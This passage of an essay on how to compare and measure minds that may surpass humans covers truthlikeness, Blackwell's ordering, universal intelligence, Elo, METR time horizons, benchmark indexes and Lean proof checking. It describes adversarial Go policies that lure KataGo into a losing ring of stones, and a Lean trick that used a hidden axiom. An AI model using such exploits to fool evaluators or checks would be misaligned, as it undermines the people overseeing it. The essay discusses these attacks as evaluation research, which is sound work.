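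Independent agreement is harder to get for intelligence than for temperature. Two air thermometers filled to different densities are unlikely to share the same fault by accident, but two intelligence tests by people who went to the same schools and read the same books could easily share one. Mathematical definitions of intelligence don't entirely escape this difficulty, since their scores depend on the choice of a reference machine. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which is some evidence that the tests have something in common. But this is a fact about humans, and other minds may combine abilities differently, as a squirrel with a superb memory for acorns shows.

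The largest difference is that the principle of single value may not apply to intelligence. If two thermometers give different readings for the same bath, at least one is wrong, but two tests that give different results for the same mind may both be right, because they may measure different abilities. If Kevin Kelly is right that intelligence has no single dimension, it makes no sense to look for one true reading of it. So the example of temperature supports claims about particular abilities much better than claims about intelligence in general. It gives the least support to claims about how well a life is going, because nobody has anything like two independently built instruments for measuring that.

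### When the concepts themselves change

Touch, mercury and air were all ways to tell how hot something was. But some changes in science have altered the questions as well as the answers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists before and after a revolution may use different concepts, and even disagree about what a theory should explain. He called such outlooks incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. A mind that had rebuilt its concepts might differ from its earlier self in the same way.

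Kuhn thought that science makes progress, in that later theories are generally better at solving the problems scientists set themselves, but he denied that this brings them closer to a final truth about what the world is really like. A new theory must solve some outstanding problem and keep most of its predecessor's ability to solve others, though it may lose some explanations. Chemists who believed that metals contained phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, could explain why metals resemble one another, and the chemistry that replaced theirs at first could not. Counting solved problems is therefore useful only when the gains clearly outweigh the losses, or when both sides agree about which problems matter.

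Alasdair MacIntyre offered another way to compare outlooks in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative and the philosophy of science* (1977). People face an epistemological crisis when they find that their way of making sense of things has broken down, as Hamlet does when he returns to Denmark. According to the account Corfield (2006) quotes in *More about MacIntyre*, they resolve it by constructing a new narrative that explains both how they could intelligently have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs misled them so badly. Their criteria of truth may change in the process, so MacIntyre thinks nobody can claim more than "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

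Corfield applies this to mathematics. He imagines a Chinese mathematician in 1600 who has mastered the classical *Nine Chapters* and then learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. Today we could translate both into set theory and check whether each result is correct, but the translation wouldn't show which results were worth proving. To judge that, Corfield thinks, mathematicians need stories about where their subject has come from and where it is going. A posthuman and its evaluators could similarly share a language for checking proofs but disagree about which proofs matter.

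In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) took up MacIntyre's idea and asked what makes the move from one outlook to another a gain. He argued that we can compare outlooks by how well each explains the other, without having to score each separately against the facts. If the later outlook explains the earlier one's successes and failures, and the earlier one can't do the same for the later, only the move from the earlier to the later is a gain.

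Taylor's main example is Galileo. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it. They could not explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon, and they searched for something that was still pushing it. Once people accepted that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, they could explain the cannonball and see why the search had failed. The Aristotelians already knew they could not explain the cannonball's motion, so they too had a reason to accept the new view.

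Taylor thinks the purpose of science is a harder case. For Plato and Aristotle, understanding the universe meant grasping a meaningful order and living in harmony with it. Galileo's successors sought the kind of understanding that a mechanic has of an engine. By the older standard, the greater control over nature that the new science gave people was irrelevant. Taylor says neither side would have won a debate held before either had any results. But people have always recognised that knowing how to get things done is one kind of understanding, and the older view implied that it could never achieve much. When it did, defenders of the older view could not explain why, while the older view posed no similar problem for the new science.

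Taylor also describes cases where we trust a later view because we know we reached it by removing an error. A man resents a woman and assumes that nobody can both love and resent the same person, so he is unsure whether he loves her. When he sees that this assumption is false, he trusts his new judgement that he loves her. He doesn't need a separate test of how well each judgement fits the facts.

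This last kind of argument is risky when the changed mind is the one making it. Someone who joins a cult may also say that a confusion has lifted, and may fluently explain why outsiders still fail to see. The laboratory's system could say that the staff find nothing new in its work because they lack the concepts, but that would explain any failure of theirs. MacIntyre's and Taylor's test is much better when the new account also has to explain the old one's successes in detail and produce results that surprise people who still hold the old one. The cannonball and engine examples meet this requirement, but the system's explanation of its critics meets it only if it implies something they can check.

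Taylor's arguments are comparative. They can show that moving from one position to another is an improvement, without showing that the second position is correct. He accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures. An evaluator who uses his approach should be prepared to find that neither standard can explain the other, and that the comparison gives no verdict.

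### Miller's weather forecasts

*Beyond Relativism* defends MacIntyre as holding that progress means becoming less incoherent and getting closer to the truth. The philosopher David Miller found a difficulty with the idea of getting closer to the truth. Even when everyone agrees about the facts, the words we use to state two false theories may determine which one is closer to the truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out his example. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A gets only the heat wrong, forecast B gets the heat and the rain wrong, and forecast C gets everything wrong. A seems closest to the truth and C furthest.

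Now imagine people who have no basic words for "rainy" or "windy". They call weather Minnesotan if it is hot and rainy, or neither. They call it Arizonan if it is hot and windy, or neither. In their language, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Under Forecast A, the weather is rainy and windy but not hot, so it is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. Under Forecast C, the weather is not hot, not rainy and not windy, so it is both Minnesotan and Arizonan.

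| Forecast | In our words | Errors | In their words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| B | Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| C | Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

A and C have changed places, although the forecasts and the weather are the same. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. We can call "Minnesotan" an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy", but speakers of the other language can say the same of our word "rainy", which they can define as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither".

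The example also raises a problem for a method that seemed safe earlier, which ranks one mind above another if it does better in some respect and worse in none. In our language, A is right about everything B is, and also about the rain. But in the other language, B is right about everything A is, and also about whether the weather is Minnesotan. So the method is safe only once we have settled which respects to count.

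Counting all the consequences of each forecast doesn't show which is closest to the truth. Karl Popper, who first tried to define closeness to the truth, compared all the true and false consequences of each theory. Hot, rainy and windy can combine in 8 ways, so there are 256 different statements about which combination might be the actual one. Each complete forecast implies 128 of these statements. If the forecast is false in any way, exactly 64 of the 128 are true and 64 are false, so A, B and C tie. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that on Popper's definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

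One reply is that some words pick out real divisions in nature and others don't. For example, rain wets the ground on both hot and cold days. But Minnesotan days include hot wet ones and cool dry ones, which have few effects in common, so we learn little about what will happen next from knowing that a day is Minnesotan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that causal relations of this kind might help us identify the genuine properties. But we may not know which properties are genuine, and then we can't be sure which theory is closer to the truth. This reply also doesn't automatically favour our current words, because if a posthuman's vocabulary let it predict things that ours did not, we would have some reason to think its words were better.

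Tichý instead replied that the two languages don't describe the same possibilities. In our language, the truth and forecast A are neighbours because they differ on only one basic question, but in the other language they differ on all three. If a possibility's place among its neighbours is part of what it is, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth stay the same under translation. A calculation in *Verisimilitude Vindicated* takes "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" as basic and gives the ranking we would expect in that language. These replies remove the contradiction, but they leave an evaluator with two rankings and no reason to prefer either, unless some sets of concepts are better than others.

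An evaluator with a particular purpose can often choose. A farmer deciding whether to water a field needs to know whether it will rain, and forecast A is right about that while forecast C is wrong. A is the better forecast for the farmer in any language, because translation doesn't change what either forecast predicts about rain.

The laboratory's staff have to make such a choice when they count errors in proofs. Suppose one proof contains a false lemma (a minor result that later steps rely on) which makes five lines wrong, and three other proofs each contain one isolated wrong line. The old version of the system finds only the five lines, and the new version finds only the three isolated mistakes. The old version wins by five to three if the staff count wrong lines, but the new version wins by three to one if they count separate mistakes. If they want to know how many of the four proofs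 they can now repair, they should count separate mistakes, but they should decide how to count before they see which version wins.

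## Choose a scale that runs past human performance

The staff's count of planted errors stops at 10,000, so once a version of the system finds them all, no later version can score higher, even if it is better. Researchers often stop at a lower point. According to Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, they conventionally treat a problem as solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. But if two systems both pass that baseline, this doesn't show which one is better.

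To compare such machines, an evaluator needs a scale that can rank one above another even when both are better than every human. Four kinds are available, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Kind of scale | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|
| One mind does at least as well for every goal | The list of possible situations is right |
| Average performance over all environments | The weights on the environments are right |
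| Ratings from contests | Results against some opponents predict results against others |
| Human working time, or many tests combined | The pattern among measured tasks continues beyond them |

### One view that serves every goal

The statistician David Blackwell showed how to rank two sources of information without choosing a goal. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he counted one source as at least as good as a second if everyone could expect to do at least as well with it, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. He proved that this holds exactly when someone could imitate the second source using only the first, by merging or scrambling the first source's reports.

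Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, 1 to 4. A sharp-eyed agent can tell all four apart, so it names the state correctly every time. A "low-high" agent can only tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so it has to guess within the pair and is right half the time. The low-high agent can't do better than the sharp-eyed agent on any task, because the sharp-eyed agent could always ignore the extra detail and act as the low-high agent would.

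An "odd-even" agent, which separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}, also names the state correctly half the time. It always knows whether the number is odd but has to guess whether it is low, while the reverse is true of the low-high agent. Neither can imitate the other, so they are neither ranked nor equal under Blackwell's ordering.

Blackwell's ordering can rank abilities above the human level. If a posthuman can tell apart every pair of colours that we can, and also two shades of red that look identical to us, the ordering ranks its colour vision above ours. We don't need to know what it wants the extra shades for. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so the ordering doesn't rank their colour vision against ours. Renaming the states doesn't change the ordering, so it avoids the problem with Miller's weather forecasts, but the evaluator still has to know what the possible states are.

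Blackwell assumed that people make the best possible use of their information. His ordering therefore doesn't directly cover a mind that sees the same proof as before and reasons about it better. The staff can get round this by treating the system's verdict on each line as a source of information about whether the line is wrong. The old version flagged 61% of the planted errors. Suppose it also flagged 10% of the correct lines. Here are three possible results for the new version:

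| Wrong lines flagged | Correct lines flagged | Compared with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 10% | Better |
| 64% | 20% | Worse |
| 80% | 20% | Unranked |

The middle result is surprising, because the new version finds more errors. But the staff could keep the old version's flags and also flag, at random, one in nine of the lines it had passed. They would then flag 65.3% of the wrong lines and 20% of the correct ones, which beats the new version without any new skill. In the last row, the new version is better for someone who needs to avoid missing errors, and the old one is better for someone who has little time to investigate false alarms.

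Blackwell's result has exceptions. If naming the state earns 1 unit and telling all four states apart uses up 0.6, the sharp-eyed agent is left with 0.4, while the low-high agent earns 0.5 on average and uses up nothing. Information can also do harm when other people know that someone has it. A homeowner who can foresee floods but can't prevent them might be better off with worse foresight, because he will find it hard to buy insurance. The insurer expects him to apply only in years when his house is about to flood.

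The main drawback is that most pairs of minds will be unranked, since a single task on which the old version does better prevents a verdict. Ranking every pair requires deciding how much each task counts.

### Averaging over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they took the range to include every environment that a computer program could produce:

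Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all environments. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. An agent therefore gets more credit for doing well in a simple environment than in a complicated one. An environment whose program is 30 bits longer than another's counts about a billionth as much.

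The formula doesn't refer to humans, so a machine's score can rise far beyond ours. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. But people can approximate it by testing an agent on a sample of short programs.

A harder problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, a specific general-purpose computer that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. On one machine, the maze's program is 1 bit long and the market's is 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

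| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the market | Score if the maze is simpler | Score if the market is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Ada scores as more intelligent with one reference machine and Ben with the other, although neither has changed. Changing the reference machine can therefore reverse their order, unlike switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but never which of two baths is hotter.

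Program lengths on two general-purpose machines are known to differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program. This is reassuring when programs are very long, but it doesn't help much here, because a difference of only 2 bits in each length reversed the ranking of Ada and Ben, and a difference of 100 bits would multiply a weight by about 10^30.

Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how much such a score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Someone can design a machine whose shortest program produces a world that gives zero reward forever after any action. That world then gets nearly all the weight, so an agent that never does anything scores close to the maximum. The same method works for any fixed way of behaving that a computer can carry out. Leike and Hutter concluded that scores of this kind are entirely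 subjective.

They also proved that, across all computable environments, any way of behaving that beats another in some environments loses to it in others. Wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one choice and heavily penalizes the other. An evaluator therefore can't avoid weighting the environments by looking for an agent that does at least as well in all of them.

Most of these worlds are bizarre, and nobody would choose the idle agent's machine in good faith. An evaluator could fix an ordinary reference machine before testing anyone, and might find that several ordinary machines give the same ranking, which would be decent evidence for it. But we would then be trusting the ranking because we judged that those machines give sensible weights to the environments we care about, and the formula was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

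### Ratings from contests

In a contest, the minds set each other's tasks. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use, which predicts results from the gap between two ratings. If player A has rating R(A) and player B has R(B), then A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw counting half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player 400 points ahead expects 1/1.1, or about 91%. After each game, both ratings move towards whatever would have predicted the result better.

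Ratings can rise above the best human's because not every player has to play every other. Suppose the best human has a rating of 2,850. An engine that scores 91% against her gets a rating of about 3,250. A second engine that scores 91% against the first gets about 3,650, and a third that scores 91% against the second gets about 4,050. Against the human, the second engine should score about 99% and the third about 99.9%, so it would take a very long match against her to tell them apart. If the second and third engines play each other, the difference is clear within a few dozen games.

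DeepMind built such a chain for the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues rated that version at 3,739, a later version called AlphaGo Master at 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. No human could have supplied the comparison between the last two, but their ratings imply a score of about 87% for AlphaGo Zero, and it won their match 89 games to 11.

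Elo's formula assumes that strength is a single quantity. Rock, paper and scissors would all earn the same rating, since each wins half its games against the other two, so the formula would predict an even contest between rock and scissors, which rock always wins. The assumption also fails in Go. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs beat it easily. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat KataGo himself.

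So amateurs beat the odd program, the odd program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats nearly all amateurs. No three ratings can represent this, because the amateurs would need a rating both higher and lower than KataGo's. KataGo's rating still predicted its results well against the players it normally met, but poorly against someone looking for its weaknesses.

KataGo's developers and the researchers tried to fix the fault. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

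An evaluator who rates minds by contests should therefore include some opponents whose only purpose is to find mistakes, and report the worst results alongside the average. Keeping old versions in the pool of opponents also helps, because if each version of a self-improving system learns only to beat the one before, the tenth could in principle lose to the first.

### Measuring in human working time

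A rating of 5,185 means little to someone who doesn't follow Go. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure with a more familiar unit. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates an AI's time horizon. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how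 long the AI works on them. When AIs succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the curve in its simplest form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If t is in minutes, α is 6 and β is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of success when log₂(t) is 6, so its horizon is 64 minutes. The same AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

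GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its horizon doesn't mean that it had an even chance on each two-hour task. The time a task takes people is a fairly good guide to how difficult it is for an AI, but tasks of the same length can be very different.

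Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect a straight line for longer tasks either, and there may be another flat or steep stretch among them.

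The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how much this matters. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore better established than any one horizon, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

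By May 2026 the scale was running out of tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days.

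The new tasks also include some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on software tasks and still do worse than people at other tasks.

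### Putting many tests on one scale

Most tests are useful only over a short range. On a very hard one all the early models score nothing, and on an easy one all the recent models score nearly 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 such tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models and this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

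C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a percentage: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and 4 becomes 98%.

Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks in this example. A weak model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A medium model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. A strong model scores 88% on the hard benchmark and hasn't taken the easy one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the weak model's capability is 0 and the medium model's is 2. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 2, and the strong model's capability is 4. We can compare the weak and strong models even though they took no test in common, and predict that the strong model would score 98% on the easy benchmark. This is Elo's method with benchmarks in place of opponents. When α is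 1, a gap of one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

A single score doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. The scale is also least certain at the top, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are.

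The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Because the zero is arbitrary, we can't divide one model's score by another's to find how many times as capable it is. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, which gives GPT-4 a capability score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, a ratio of 1.66. If they had put zero one unit higher, the scores would be 0.60 and 1.65, a ratio of 2.75.

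They also found that capability predicts METR's horizons fairly well, through the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), in minutes. For GPT-4 this gives 3.8 minutes, close to METR's figure, and for GPT-5 about 3 hours, which is somewhat too long. The two scales rank models in the same order but give different impressions of progress:

| Model | Capability | Gain | Horizon from the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
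| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 23 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 minutes | 158 minutes |

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the one before when measured by capability, but eight times as large when measured by horizon. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody can settle how much larger one step is than another without a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter. He thinks no measure of AI capability meets this condition.

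If he is right, we can often say that one mind is more capable than another but not how much more. This is a serious problem for predictions of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that advocates expect machines with two or three "orders of magnitude" more general intelligence than humans, and that in one of Bostrom's models intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. A horizon can grow a thousandfold because a task of zero length is a real zero, but the zero on a capability scale can be moved, which changes the ratio between any two scores. A mind with a thousandfold longer horizon can do much longer tasks, which is impressive but doesn't show that it is a thousand times more intelligent.

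Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, keeps an updated version of the scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that estimates the scale's uncertainty better. Anthropic has adapted the same method and adds its own internal tests, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### Predicting text

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for pretraining loss, a measure that needs neither human task times nor benchmark questions. It measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their systems.

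Next-word prediction is a scale that runs past human performance. By 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had found that even quite small language models predict the next word better than people do. Those models were far worse than people at most other things, so it would be a mistake to read too much into a superhuman score.

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own losses. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he also objects that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more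 reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss on their private code, so outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss falls.

Kaplan's figures, as oaoage gives them, show how far loss and test results can come apart:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
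| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best of the four models at predicting text, but only third at answering questions. GPT-4o and o1 would look the same if we compared only their loss.

The measures also show different rates of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Two combined indexes, including Epoch's, show no such acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing more text before answering.

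Loss and the indexes may both be accurate, since loss measures a model that has only learned to predict text, while the indexes measure the finished product that answers questions. An evaluator has to decide which of the two the claim of improvement is about.

### When no human can supply the anchor

If a task is beyond every human, nobody can time a person doing it. METR can still ask experts how long a person would need, but they would be guessing. For some tasks, no amount of time may be enough.

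Another option is to infer the human time from a combined index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred this way with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and has found that AIs do worse on messier ones. An evaluator interested in real research can't correct for that by extending a trend measured on tidy tasks.

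Human time can also serve as a scale when people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave each person eight working hours to make a program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison did not require knowing how long the job would take without AI.

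Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to test teams of people and AI far more often, because AI that works well with people is more useful to them than AI that merely replaces them. But a team's result can mislead as a measure of the AI alone. They cite earlier work in which a more accurate AI made the team perform worse, because its human partners found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. An AI far more capable than us could easily score lower on this measure as it improved.

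In the METR pilot, however, the score was a program's running time. A program that used to take an hour and now takes ten minutes is six times faster, regardless of who rewrote it or whether anyone understands how. Measures like this have a true zero and don't stop at human performance. But each covers only one kind of achievement, and most of what people hope for from a better mind can't be measured this way.

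The laboratory's staff could turn their test into a contest in which each version of the system plants errors in correct proofs for the other versions to find. Ratings could keep rising even after every version had outgrown the staff's 10,000. The staff would need to keep the original version in the pool and add a few opponents built to exploit blind spots. They would also need a way to confirm that a planted error really is an error once the proofs are too hard for them to follow.

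## Check results that no evaluator understands

If the laboratory's system plants an error in a proof that the staff cannot follow, it can still show them that the error is real. Suppose the system changes a line to "n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n" and gives 40 as a counterexample. The staff calculate 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so they know the line is false without understanding the rest of the proof.

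Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who looks for a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 is 8,051. This check works equally well whether the numbers came from a genius, a computer or a lucky guess, so it doesn't show how good the finder is at factoring in general.

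The advantage depends on the claim. For many claims, it is much easier to show that they are wrong than that they are right. A single factor would refute the claim that 8,053 is prime, but confirming it by division requires ruling out all 24 primes up to 89.

### A proof in 17 million lines

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs. An author writes each step in enough detail that a small program, called a kernel, can test whether it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, however ingenious, so the test works even if nobody understands the argument.

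The most famous result checked this way is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the conjecture is that every other number where it equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions. He did not publish an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

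The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.) They had confirmed four things:

- The Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one.
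- Several proof checkers accept the proof.

Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so a fault in one was unlikely to recur in the others. Two come with a proof, assuming only set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

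Rubinstein also listed the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes without proving. A prank from two months earlier shows why this is necessary. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines of code that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The security company had found a function for cutting up text that gave one result by its logical definition and another when the computer ran it. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The trick needed an extra axiom, that the compiled program's results are correct, and this appeared in the fake proof's list of axioms, so the kernel was not at fault. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

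Checks like these need little insight but a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, describes how Anthropic asked the post's author to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's machine ran out of memory, and the author made no claims about the code until Anthropic had lent them a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

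### What people still had to read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but a person has to decide whether that is the theorem mathematicians meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any attempted proof.

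Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake. A statement that is weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily think so.

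People had very little to read for the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statement for the hypothesis and its generalizations, or 24 with the list of axioms. The main line requires the real part of s to be ½ for every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, excluding the negative even numbers and 1.

David Loeffler, who wrote the formal statement, did not exclude 1 at first, and two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Michael Stoll explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that a value of 0 would have made the statement trivially false. By luck, the value is about −0.977, so the exclusion makes no difference.

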